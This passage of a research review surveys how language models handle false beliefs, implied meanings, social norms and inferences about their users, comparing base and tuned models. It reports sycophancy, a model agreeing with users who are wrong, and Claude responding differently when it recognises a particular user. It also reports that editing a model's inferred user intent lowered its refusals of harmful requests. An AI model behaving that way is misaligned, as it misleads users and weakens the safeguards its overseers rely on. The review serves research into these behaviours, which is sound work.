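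In the test of indirect requests, a speaker in a room with a broken heater says that it is cold. If she doesn't know the heater is broken, she may be asking someone to turn it on. If she knows, she is probably just complaining. The tuned GPT-3 model judged every such remark to be a request. People were only 63% accurate, but their answers did depend on what the speaker knew. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that GPT-3 matched people on this test.

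The test with numbers shows a similar weakness. David orders three pizzas of a kind that almost always has cheese in the crust. He says he has looked at all three and two have cheese in the crust. People infer that the third doesn't, because otherwise he would have said "three". GPT-3 considered two and three about equally likely. Larger base models did no better than small ones on this test or on indirect requests, but they did better on the other tests where the researchers compared base models.

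Four of the six tests varied what a character knew, and in all four this knowledge affected people's answers in ways that GPT-3's probabilities did not capture. Trott and colleagues had already found the same for false beliefs. Jones and colleagues concluded that language statistics are enough to produce roughly humanlike answers on several tests, but that people may also draw on other resources. As before, a better language model might account for more of the effect.

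### When "not enough information" counts as a mistake

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, the study of 1,907 people mentioned earlier, used tests of false belief, irony, hints, strange stories and social blunders. About 50 people took each test in the main comparison, and each model took it in 15 separate chats. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hints and strange stories. GPT-3.5 matched people on hints and strange stories but scored lower on irony.

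The researchers who gave GPT-4 the published tests also wrote new items for each one, and found no significant difference in its performance. So the objection that Keller and Eisenmann report, that GPT-4 had probably seen the published tests in training, doesn't explain its scores well. But its lead over people may depend on the choice of test, because it scored about 10 percentage points below people on another set of tasks, which Chen and others wrote from scratch.

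GPT-4 seemed to fail only on social blunders. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt. But when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually replied that the story didn't provide enough information, which is literally true but was scored as wrong.

The researchers then asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 now answered correctly every time, so it could make the inference but had avoided committing to it. The researchers suspect that this hedging came from training meant to stop the model from making things up. They tested only chat models, so they couldn't check whether a base model would have committed to an answer. The same hedging may have lowered scores on the social-blunder dataset used by Shapira and colleagues, where a model could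 lose all credit for a story by giving one noncommittal answer.

LLaMA2-70B, a chat model that had done worse than people on irony, hints and strange stories, got nearly perfect scores on the original blunder test, where the right answer was always that the speaker didn't know. To find out whether the model was just assuming ignorance, the researchers wrote versions in which the remark implied that the speaker did know, and neutral versions that implied neither. LLaMA2-70B's answers to these two versions did not differ significantly, while GPT-4's did. In the neutral version, GPT-4 said it was unsure in 42 of 90 answers, compared with 28 of 303 for people.

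Models have also outscored people on tests of emotional intelligence. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* cites a study in which six models averaged 81% on five such tests, compared with 56% for people. The human figure came from the tests' original validation studies, not from new participants.

### Social and physical knowledge in base models

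The best evidence on what pretraining provides comes from *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024), which tested 20 open models, most of them base models, on 11 kinds of basic knowledge. Each item has two contexts and two conclusions. For example, "Ann is being polite towards Bo" fits "Ann is respecting Bo", while "Ann is being rude towards Bo" fits "Ann is insulting Bo". The model has to give each conclusion a higher probability after its matching context than after the other. Guessing would score 50%.

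| Domain | Example of a matching pair | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | Being polite to someone → respecting them | 85.9% | 100% |
| Social properties | Can be depended upon → trustworthy | 83.9% | 99.7% |
| Material dynamics | The item is a liquid → someone can pour it | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| Social relations | Pays someone's salary → is that person's boss | 76.1% | 99.2% |
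| Agent properties | Likes the ball less than the book → prefers the book | 68.3% | 97.5% |
| Physical relations | Takes up more space → is bigger | 62.7% | 88.6% |
| Spatial relations | The piano is in front of Ali, who turns left → it is on his right | 61.5% | 95.8% |

Models did better in the social domains than in most of the physical ones, even after the researchers controlled for sentence length, word frequency and item design. Instruction tuning made no consistent difference.

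The results don't divide neatly between social and physical knowledge, however. Models did almost as poorly at inferring a person's preferences as at inferring the size or position of an object, and they did well on what people can do with liquids and fabrics. Word associations may explain some of this. "Liquid" often occurs near "pour", and "polite" near "respect", but "left" and "right" occur in much the same contexts. A simple measure of word association predicted where the models did well, but not where people did.

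Models trained on much less text did badly on EWoK. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers compete to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, which is more than most children have heard by age 13. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that the winning model scored 86.1% on a grammar test but only 58.4% on EWoK, where most others scored close to 50%. They suggest that the training text may lack the relevant knowledge, or that current networks learn grammar more readily than facts about the world.

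*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) used speech recorded in the homes of 20 families with children aged six months to three years. A small GPT-2 model trained on all 2.8 million tokens scored 67% on grammar, up from an average of 55% for models trained on one family's speech, but its EWoK score stayed at 50%. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether the models learned anything about social life before they learned about objects. The results do show that learning such things from words alone takes far more words than a child hears, though a child can also learn by watching, for example by seeing what happens after somebody is rude.

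### What text states and what it leaves out

These results suggest a distinction between social knowledge that text states outright and knowledge that a reader must infer from events. Dictionaries, advice columns and ordinary sentences state that a dependable person is trustworthy. Novels often name an emotion along with its cause, or add that a character spoke "sarcastically". A model can learn such connections from nearby words. They are easy to learn because they require little computation and each one helps the model predict many other sentences, which often reduces the training loss.

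Other knowledge depends on the details of a particular situation. No book states what David's remark implies about the third pizza, so a reader has to infer it from what David saw, what he said and what he could have said instead. Text contains examples of such reasoning, but writers rarely spell out the steps.

EWoK offers a modest test of this explanation, because some of its contexts express a concept directly and others only imply it. Models did slightly but reliably better on the direct ones. EPITOME's results also fit the explanation. GPT-3 explained white lies and sarcasm, which are familiar enough to have names, much better than it interpreted remarks in light of what the speaker knew. But the researchers did not count how often the training text states each kind of knowledge, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

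Base models can acquire some knowledge that requires inference. If someone answers "I have to work" when asked to a party, a reader infers that the answer is no. On a test of such replies, the original GPT-3 had scored 57.7%, where guessing would give about 50%. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, repeated the test with newer base models. Three sizes of OLMo 2 scored between 70.5% and 75.5%, and a Qwen 3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored 63.8%. The newer models were much smaller than GPT-3, so better or more plentiful training text probably accounts for much of the improvement.

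Politeness seems to contradict the distinction, since text is full of advice about it. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to suitable and unsuitable replies, such as "It's pretty" and "I hate it" in answer to "Do you like my dress?"

| What the better reply does | Small models, up to 10 million words | Small models, up to 100 million words | OLMo-1B, 3 trillion tokens | Children aged 6–7 |
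|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives enough information | 48% | 58% | 76% | 58% |
| Avoids needless information | 47% | 59% | 83% | 78% |
| Is believable | 69% | 74% | 83% | 100% |
| Is relevant | 61% | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| Is polite | 63% | 64% | 67% | 93% |

Politeness barely improved with more data. Askari and colleagues take this as a sign that socially grounded norms don't emerge automatically from large-scale pretraining, but one base model with a billion parameters and a comparison group of eight children are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

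The test also measures different things in children and models. The children had to point out the puppet that gave the silly answer, while the models only had to predict a reply. People in novels and online arguments do say "I hate it", so a model could classify that reply as rude and still give it a high probability. Low scores on politeness may therefore come from predicting that people will break the norm, rather than from failing to learn it.

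### Norms, and what happens when people break them

Current models do very well when researchers ask them about norms directly. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. Americans had rated how appropriate each one was, from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than those of any of the 555 participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of them, GPT-5 better than 97.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

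The comparison favours the models. The researchers asked the models to estimate the average American rating, but asked the participants for their own opinions. A participant who knows that most people disapprove of crying on a bus, but doesn't mind it, would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues argue that such ratings mostly reflect people's sense of a shared norm, but it would have been fairer to ask participants to guess the average too. All four models had also been through post-training, so their accuracy can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

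Different models tended to make similar errors. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, while people gave it 6.4. It rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0, while people gave it 7.7. Both behaviours are so ordinary that writers have little reason to call them acceptable, so a model that learns norms from complaints and advice might rate them too low. This wouldn't explain why GPT-4.5 also overrated some behaviour, such as kissing at the cinema.

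Two studies from September 2026 found larger gaps. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* compared models' estimates with ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The finding in its title means that accurate estimates for the United States don't guarantee accuracy elsewhere.

*Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) examined how people react when somebody breaks a norm. Models predicted more punishment and intervention than people reported, while people preferred restraint. Open models overestimated observers' anger by up to 27%, and closed models overestimated their contempt for strangers and distant acquaintances by up to 18%. The models' answers also varied less than people's.

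We would expect this pattern if models learn about reactions mainly from the ones people write down. A quarrel on a train usually makes a better story than a passenger who is annoyed but says nothing. Post-training could produce the same bias if it rewards models for condemning bad behaviour. Comparing base and tuned versions of the same model would help separate these explanations.

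## Pretraining or instruction tuning as the source of the scores

The models that did well in Kosinski (2023) had been instruction-tuned. Their scores can't show what next-token prediction produces by itself, because the ability could have come from the tuning.

Trott and colleagues found that base GPT-3 completed 60.4% of the passages correctly and the tuned text-davinci-002 completed 73.4%. Both did better than guessing, so pretraining seems to account for part of the score. Tuning may not account for all of the difference between them, since the later davinci models also had extra training on computer code.

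Instruction tuning could raise a model's score by teaching it to work out what people believe. It could also raise the score by teaching the model to answer questions properly, which would reveal an ability it already had. Theory of mind would be a byproduct of pretraining only in the second case.

### Base models against schoolchildren

In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) used four tests designed for people to compare four base models and seven tuned ones with 73 children aged seven to ten. The younger children took three of the tests and the older children took the fourth.

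| Test | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Sally–Anne | Three of four above the children | Four of seven well above the children |
| Sally–Anne with a belief about a belief | At or below the children | Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 above the children |
| Strange Stories (lies, jokes and sarcasm) | Mostly below, except on the hardest stories | Several large models level with the children or above |
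| Imposing Memory (beliefs nested up to five deep) | All below the children | Almost all below, with GPT-4 the main exception |

Averaged over all the tests, no base model reached the children's level, while several large tuned models did. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that tuning resembles part of a human upbringing. Children are rewarded for coordinating well with other people and may be left out if they don't. Tuning similarly rewards a model for cooperating with its user, which may strengthen its ability to take a partner's perspective. The researchers also allow for a more modest effect, in which tuning teaches the model to apply appropriately what the base model already knows.

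The averages are weak evidence for either version, because most of the tuned models also differed from the base models in size and training data. The most closely matched pairs don't favour tuning. The 7-billion-parameter Falcon held up on the hardest questions about beliefs about beliefs, while its tuned version failed all of them. Base GPT-3 scored higher than the children on the standard Sally–Anne test, but the tuned text-davinci-003 did unusually badly on it.

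The test formats also differed, with tuned models answering questions and base models completing sentences. When the researchers asked for an explanation, they gave the base models the correct answer first, because those models often went off topic. This should have helped the base models, but Imposing Memory had the longest prompts, which may have hurt them. The children's scores were also easy to exceed. They averaged only 0.45 and 0.225 out of 1 on the Sally–Anne tests, probably because they had to read the stories on a screen and type their reasons.

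### PaLM and Flan-PaLM

A fairer comparison uses two versions of the same model. Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM both have 540 billion parameters and the same pretraining, but only Flan-PaLM has had instruction tuning. Street, Siy and colleagues tested both, along with three other models, in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026; first version released in 2024).

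They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each followed by 20 true-or-false statements. Half of the statements nested between two and six mental states, as in "I think that you believe that she knows". The other half were about facts in the story and had similar length and complexity. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Statements about mental states | Statements about facts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.4% | 97.5% |
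| GPT-4 | 88.6% | 94.3% |
| Flan-PaLM | 84.3% | 93.6% |
| PaLM | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 62.9% |
| LaMDA | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Street and colleagues suggest that a model of PaLM's size has the potential for theory of mind but needs tuning to realise it. The right-hand column suggests a simpler explanation. Tuning raised the score by 25 percentage points on mental states and by 34 on facts, so most of the gain was not specific to mental states. PaLM's 59.6% on facts is not far above the score of LaMDA, which answered "true" to everything, although Street and colleagues describe PaLM as doing well on facts.

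PaLM apparently had trouble with true/false questions of any kind. It answered "true" 73.2% of the time when the options were worded "true or false", and 47.1% when they were worded "false or true". Flan-PaLM's answers barely changed with the order. This result favours the view that tuning helps a model express what it learned in pretraining, but because PaLM also failed on the facts, its score can't show how well it tracked the characters' beliefs.

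To measure "adult human performance", the researchers had more than 29,000 people each judge a single statement, and counted the majority's answer as the human answer. GPT-4 therefore came close to a crowd's verdict, which is usually more accurate than one person's. It scored higher than the crowd on statements with six mental states (93% against 82%) and lower on those with five (82% against 98%).

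A newer study, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), tested beliefs about another character's false belief by having models complete a sentence instead of answering true/false questions. The base version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 9%, and the tuned version scored 94%. The base model consistently named the object's true colour instead of the colour the character had in mind.

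Base models with up to 32 billion parameters failed this test, but those with 7 and 14 billion parameters could reach nearly perfect scores when the researchers gave them an explicit scaffold. The scores with the scaffold weaken the case that tuning creates the ability. The researchers therefore interpret the failure as a limit on what base models display, and leave open whether the models can do the underlying computation. The scores with the scaffold are weaker evidence of the models' own ability if the scaffold supplies much of the reasoning.

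### Asking a question and reading probabilities

Researchers can test the same belief in several ways. Here are three for the false-belief version of the story about David's wine:

| Format | What follows the story | What counts as the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | "David thinks the wine is in the" | Whether "garage" or "fridge" is more probable |
| Question with the answer begun | "Where does David think the wine is?", then "David thinks the wine is in the" | Whether "garage" or "fridge" is more probable |
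| Open question | "Where does David think the wine is?" | Whatever the model writes |

To pass the completion test, a model only has to assign a higher probability to "garage" than to "fridge". To answer the open question, it has to recognise that the text calls for an answer, produce one in a suitable form and stop. A base model may fail at any of these steps even if it has made the right inference about David. A wrong answer to an open question is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability than a higher probability for the wrong word.

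Trott and colleagues compared the first two formats in a 2026 study. Asking a question raised the average score slightly, from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve. This largely rules out the possibility that completions had put tuned models at a disadvantage. It doesn't show how tuned models would do on open questions, because the researchers supplied the beginning of the answer even in the question format.

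Across all 41 models in that study, tuning did not significantly predict accuracy once the researchers controlled for the number of parameters and training tokens. It also did not predict how closely a model's log-odds matched people's answers. The base version of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 shared the top score of 74.5% with its tuned versions, which is the best evidence that a base model can do as well as a tuned one on this test.

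Tuning may still have an effect that these results miss. The models averaged only 56.4%, so many were close to guessing, and a benefit limited to the capable ones would be hard to detect. A loss on true beliefs could also cancel out a gain on false beliefs in the overall score.

For the stories about tidying a room, Drożdż and Heilbron asked open questions about where an object was and told the model to reply with a single word. On these questions, tuning raised the accuracy of OLMo 2 models by as much as 52.4 percentage points. But when they compared the probabilities of two continuations, tuning brought no general improvement, and the model with 1 billion parameters fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Using only open questions would have led to the wrong conclusion that tuning created the ability.

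These stories involve no beliefs, so tuning might affect belief tracking differently. But they show how much format can affect scores, and they cast doubt on any comparison that uses different tests for base and tuned models.

### Components that tuning strengthens

Studies of a network's internal components can test whether tuning builds something new. According to Drożdż and Heilbron's summary, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) identified circuits (groups of components that work together) that already tracked objects in base models, and found that further training strengthened them. This supports the idea that later training builds on what pretraining produced. However, the model that performed better had been trained further on arithmetic rather than on conversations with users, and the box task didn't involve anyone's beliefs.

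The more recent *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) comes closer to beliefs by studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. It compares the attention heads, which move information between tokens, in the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Tuning barely changed the heads that retrieve the right answer to a question. Other heads carry an opinion stated in the prompt. The ten strongest of these in the tuned model had an average effect on the answer of 0.116 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

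The base model therefore already had components for passing on a stated opinion, and tuning roughly doubled their influence. But the prompt in this comparison presented the wrong answer as a fact, not as someone's belief, so the heads may respond to any claim in the text. Passing on a claim is also much easier than working out an unstated belief from what somebody saw.

### What each stage of tuning changes

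"Tuning" covers several kinds of training. OLMo 2 went through three stages:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on example answers. The task is still to predict the next token, but the text consists of good replies chosen by the developers.
- **Direct preference optimisation** uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other.
- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** has the model write its own answers and rewards those that a program can check, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems.

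The first stage blurs the line between prediction and tuning, since it changes the text that the model learns from but keeps the objective.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the cooperation hypothesis on base, instruct and reasoning variants of 17 models, where "reasoning" means extra training to work through a problem before answering. They fitted a statistical model to the answers on the 192 passages. Its coefficients are changes in the natural log of the odds of a correct answer relative to the base models, so zero means no change. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals.

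| Effect | Instruct variants | Reasoning variants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | +0.33 (0.07 to 0.57) | +0.74 (0.10 to 1.39) |
| Adjustment for false beliefs with an implicit cue | +0.37 (0.02 to 0.72) | −1.09 (−1.93 to −0.24) |
| Adjustment for true beliefs | Not reported | −0.93 (−1.73 to −0.11) |

A coefficient of +0.33 multiplies the odds by about 1.4, which would raise a score of 50% to 58%. A coefficient of +0.74 would raise it to 68%. The adjustments show that instruct variants gained most on false beliefs when the last sentence described only an action, where the base models were particularly weak. Reasoning training made this weakness worse.

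The overall gain fits the cooperation hypothesis, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues call their answer to it nuanced, but the details fit less well. A model that had become better at taking another person's perspective should also do better when that person's belief is true. In OLMo 2, the first two stages of tuning raised the smaller models' false-belief scores, but tuning mostly left true-belief scores unchanged and clearly lowered those of the 32-billion-parameter model. The results also don't show that cooperation caused the gain. Researchers could test that by tuning one copy of a model on cooperative conversations and another on an equal amount of other text.

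Rivière and colleagues followed OLMo 2 through the same stages. In the 13-billion-parameter model, tuning markedly improved accuracy on false beliefs with an implicit cue but hardly changed accuracy when the last sentence contained "thinks". This is unsurprising for false beliefs, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues' figures show that the model was already 94% accurate at the end of pretraining. But it was only 19% accurate on true beliefs with the same wording, and tuning did not fix that.

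The improvement on implicit false beliefs is evidence against the view that tuning only affects expression. Both studies measured probabilities on the same unfinished sentences before and after tuning, so the tuned models had no advantage in format, and their predictions still changed.

That change could be a general shift towards naming the object's starting place rather than a better grasp of beliefs. Suppose a base model's log-odds for the starting place over the final place are −0.5 on a false-belief passage and −3 on the matching true-belief passage. It favours the final place in both, so it gets only the true-belief passage right. If tuning adds 1 to both figures, they become +0.5 and −2, and both answers are correct. The gap between them is still 2.5, so the model responds no more strongly than before to what the character saw. These numbers are invented, but a shift of this kind could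 explain why false-belief scores rose while some true-belief scores fell. Higher accuracy on one kind of passage can't distinguish such a shift from improved belief tracking.

### Reinforcement learning

The figures for reasoning variants come from four models in two families, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, which is one reason the intervals are so wide. The researchers measured next-word predictions straight after the story, without letting the models write out their reasoning first. The results therefore show a side effect of reasoning training on immediate predictions, not how well these models do when they can think a story through, which is how people normally use them.

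Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train models directly on belief tests. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that this raised scores on the kinds of test used in training, but accuracy on other tests stagnated or fell as training continued. After training on false-belief questions from a dataset called FANToM, models even did 2.1% worse on questions about the same material that asked for a list. Adding a second dataset to the training improved scores by less than 1% over the untrained models.

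This result favours a third explanation for high scores: later training can teach models the particular test. The result applies to small models, and larger ones might generalise better. The strongest models tested in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* made no errors on beliefs about false beliefs, but they had been through every stage of training. Their developers don't publish the base versions, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison of base and tuned versions.

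## What models infer about the writer or user

The characters in a belief test are fictional, but every text also has a writer, and in a chat one of the writers is the user. A base model usually gets no description of the writer and has only the text, which often reveals a good deal about the writer's age, home, education and opinions.

### Why guessing at the writer helps with prediction

How the sentence "My stomach hurts because" continues depends on who is writing. A child might blame too many sweets, a doctor might name a condition, and someone who wants a day off work might lie about eating a bad oyster. A model that can tell these writers apart will predict the next words better.

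Suppose that 1% of the people on a forum live in Melbourne. One writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre common there, and then mentions a tram. Melburnians use the first phrase 100 times as often as other people and the second word five times as often. If the two clues are independent, each one multiplies the odds:

| Text so far | Odds that the writer lives in Melbourne | Probability |
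|---|---|---|
| No clues | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| "hook turn" | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| "hook turn" and "tram" | 500 to 99 | 83% |

Now suppose the next word is "footy", which has a probability of 30% if the writer lives in Melbourne and 2% otherwise. The two clues raise the word's overall probability from 2.3% to 25%, which cuts the loss on it from 5.5 bits to 2.0. All these figures are invented.

Where a writer lives can affect the spelling, slang and topics of a whole document, so inferring it may improve many predictions. A character's false belief may affect only a word or two. This difference is a reason to expect models to learn about writers earlier in pretraining than they learn to track beliefs. But a model could learn that "footy" often follows "hook turn" without representing the writer.

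### Personal details in ordinary posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 correctly placed a writer who mentioned a hook turn in Melbourne. For their main experiment, Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles, using forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. They labelled eight attributes by hand and asked nine models to guess them from the comments.

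GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the labels that the researchers were reasonably sure of. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%), with location at 86.2% and age at 78.3%. Larger models seemed to guess better, since Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. When a commercial tool removed places, names, dates and similar details from the comments, GPT-4 could still identify about 55% of the locations from slang and context.

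These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, who could also see the forum names and search the web. The readers may have been wrong about some of the writers. *Language Models Model Us*, a blog post from 2024, avoided this problem by using dating profiles whose authors had stated their own details. GPT-3.5 read about 300 words by each author:

| Attribute | GPT-3.5 | Guessing from population figures |
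|---|---|---|
| Sex | 86% | 50% |
| Ethnicity | 82% | 60% |
| College education | 79% | 56% |
| Age (up to 30, or older) | 66% | 53% |
| Sexual orientation | 67% | 93% |

GPT-3.5 did worse at inferring sexual orientation than if it had always chosen the most common answer. Its probabilities for age were also slightly less accurate than the population figures, because it was too confident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a case in which six newer frontier models got an author's age wrong, again with poorly calibrated confidence.

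A good predictor does not always behave the way people want an assistant to. *DAIQ* (2025) asks models to guess the demographics of people who wrote neutral questions, and treats declining to guess as the correct response. Pretraining rewards guessing, because even a weak stereotype lowers the loss if it makes predictions slightly more accurate.

### User models inside chatbots

A model that guesses correctly about a user when asked may not use the same information at other times. In 2024, Yida Chen and others looked for a "user model" inside a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters. They had a language model play different kinds of users, then trained probes on the conversations. *Language Models Model Us* reports that the best probes identified age with 98% accuracy, socioeconomic status with 97%, education with 96% and gender with 94%.

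Chen and the others then displayed the readings on a dashboard while 19 people chatted with the model. The readings' average accuracy rose from about 55% to 80% as the conversations went on. Users could also correct a reading. This altered the model's internal activity and changed its answers, so the probes had found something that influenced its behaviour.

The 80% figure is a better guide to real conversations than the 98% figure. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Prompts* that the simulated users revealed who they were mostly through stereotypes in the model that played them. Probes trained on artificial clues can also be misleading. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit clue about the user. The probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar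 prompts, but only about 0.4 at recovering what the same models inferred from natural conversations.

Holmov and colleagues started with natural conversations and asked three tuned models multiple-choice questions about each user, covering 13 attributes that included income, intent and emotional state. They then compressed a model's internal activity into 128 numbers and fed these to a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They trained the compression so that the copy would give the same answers about the user as the original.

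Editing the 128 numbers changed 78% of Llama 3.1's answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size. The edits were not very precise, since they also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes. Shifting the inferred intent from adversarial to benign also reduced Llama's refusal rate on the same set of harmful requests from 98% to 62%.

Clues about a user can also affect ordinary recommendations. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations that ended with the user asking for five films and differed only in hints such as foods, hobbies and cultural references. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was white changed none. The size of the change often tracked the difference in the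 models' internal activity, with correlations of up to 0.87, and removing that difference could suppress the change.

Some of these user models may be little more than collections of associations. In experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues, a simulated user stated a gender and then discussed topics stereotypically linked to a different one. All three models sometimes inferred the user's gender from the stereotype instead of the statement. For example, Gemma 2 inferred that a man was a woman after he talked about designing clothes, a mistake that a person who remembered his introduction would not make.

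Models can also respond differently to individuals they recognise. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave models the names and email addresses of real people. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was 5 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would. The models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. Because the researchers supplied the identity, this experiment does not test whether models can infer it from someone's writing.

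### The persona hypothesis

Models may also infer how reliable a writer is. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando, et al., 2023) suggests that models learn to group writers who share features, such as a formal style and accurate statements, into "personas". On this hypothesis, a model infers from the prompt which persona is writing and continues as that persona would. It may repeat a popular myth because the question resembles those of people who believe it, even if it has also learned the correct answer.

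"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" tests whether models infer from a text how truthful its writer is likely to be. The experiments used Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, and questions that often attract false answers. A probe predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be true before the model had written any of it, with a score of about 65%, better than guessing. After Alpaca was trained on true answers to some of the questions, the share of true answers it gave to other, factually unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers instead reduced the share to 10%.

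The second result suggests that training changed a general tendency, since the new facts could not help with the test questions. But the tendency may be shallow, because many of the questions contain a false assumption and a model can improve by learning to answer "no". On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

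In a second experiment, which bears more directly on pretraining, Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to predict the next token in arithmetic equations by several invented authors. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, a symbol might truly mean addition, so that applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5, while some authors treat it as subtraction and get 1.

In one version of the data, some authors were reliable about nearly everything and others about almost nothing. The transformers predicted that a reliable author would also be right about an operator the author had never used in training. In the other version, the fully trained authors were each right about different operators, and the transformers showed no clear pattern of this kind. So next-token prediction can teach a network to generalise about an author's reliability if that reliability is consistent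 across topics in the training data. The task was easier than reading real text because every equation began with a label identifying its author.

### Thin evidence from base models

None of the studies of internal user models described above tested a base model. Evidence from pretraining alone is scattered, and much of it concerns something slightly different.

Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *SocioProbe*, trained probes to predict authors' age and gender from models that had only been pretrained. These models had learned to fill in hidden or replaced words instead of predicting the next one. For one model, the probes scored about 81% on the gender of public figures who had posted on Facebook, but only about 57% on a separate set of posts by members of Congress.

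The researchers also compared models trained on different amounts of text. The average score rose by about 5 points between 1 million and 1 billion words, and by another 8.6 points at 30 billion. They concluded that models learn about authors' demographics much more slowly than they learn grammar. This is evidence against the idea that models pick up such traits early and easily, though information about the author is less useful to a model that can use the words on both sides of a gap.

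In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether six base models and their tuned versions could tell if a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often rated human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts. Tuning made the answers worse on average. Judging a model by its answers can therefore greatly underestimate the information it holds about a writer. But simple counts of word sequences also separated the texts, so the probes may have detected only a style, not a representation of the writer.

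*Language Models Model Us* gives an anecdote in which the base version of GPT-4 named the blogger Gwern as the author of a 300-word comment, with 92% confidence. Gwern has published a great deal online, so this is weak evidence of how well the model could infer the traits of an unknown writer.

A base model can portray a type of person early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) took copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 saved at successive points in pretraining and gave them descriptions of people, such as an "Alex" who intends to cause harm. They recorded the difference in internal activity between harmful and harmless continuations, then added it to the model's activity on other prompts. Differences recorded within the first 0.22% of pretraining could already make the output more malicious, and they still worked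 on the fully tuned model. Humour barely emerged by the end of pretraining. These results don't show that a base model can recognise a type of person from a few sentences.

Tests of tuned models are an imperfect substitute for the missing tests of base models, because tuning also changes how models predict users' words. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that most tuned models leaned towards harmless content even when predicting what the user would write. It attributes this to the assistant's character rather than to anything the models had learned about users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained models to imitate human users and generally got better results when it started from base models. A base model may therefore represent users more accurately than the assistant made from it. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiments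 of Holmov and colleagues on the public base version of OLMo 3.

### Traits and current beliefs

These experiments show that tuned models can infer fairly stable traits and that these inferences affect their answers, but not that models track what a user currently believes or knows.

Suppose Priya tells a chatbot that she has a meeting at three o'clock, but her calendar, which the chatbot can read, shows that a colleague has just moved it to two. To predict that she will plan to leave at half past two, the chatbot has to represent that she has not seen the change. It may also have correctly inferred that she is an accountant in her forties who lives in Melbourne, but neither these facts nor the new meeting time helps it make this prediction.

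The two tasks also require different kinds of updating. Clues about where Priya lives accumulate over a conversation, and their order hardly matters. Her belief about the meeting can change completely when she reads one message. A fair test would use pairs of conversations that differ only in whether she has read the message, like the true-belief controls in the stories about David's wine.

Neplenbroek and colleagues followed their models through six more rounds of conversation after the user's introduction. When the topics were neutral, probes could still recover the user's stated age group more than 90% of the time from Llama 3.1, but only 67% of the time from OLMo 2. The user's age never changed, so a perfect model would have kept its first estimate. The experiment therefore tested memory rather than the ability to notice that someone has learned something.

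Holmov and colleagues came closer to a user's state of mind by reading what the model inferred about intent and emotional state. But they took only one reading per conversation and left tracking changes in these readings to future work. Their method also cannot show whether the model's inferences are correct.

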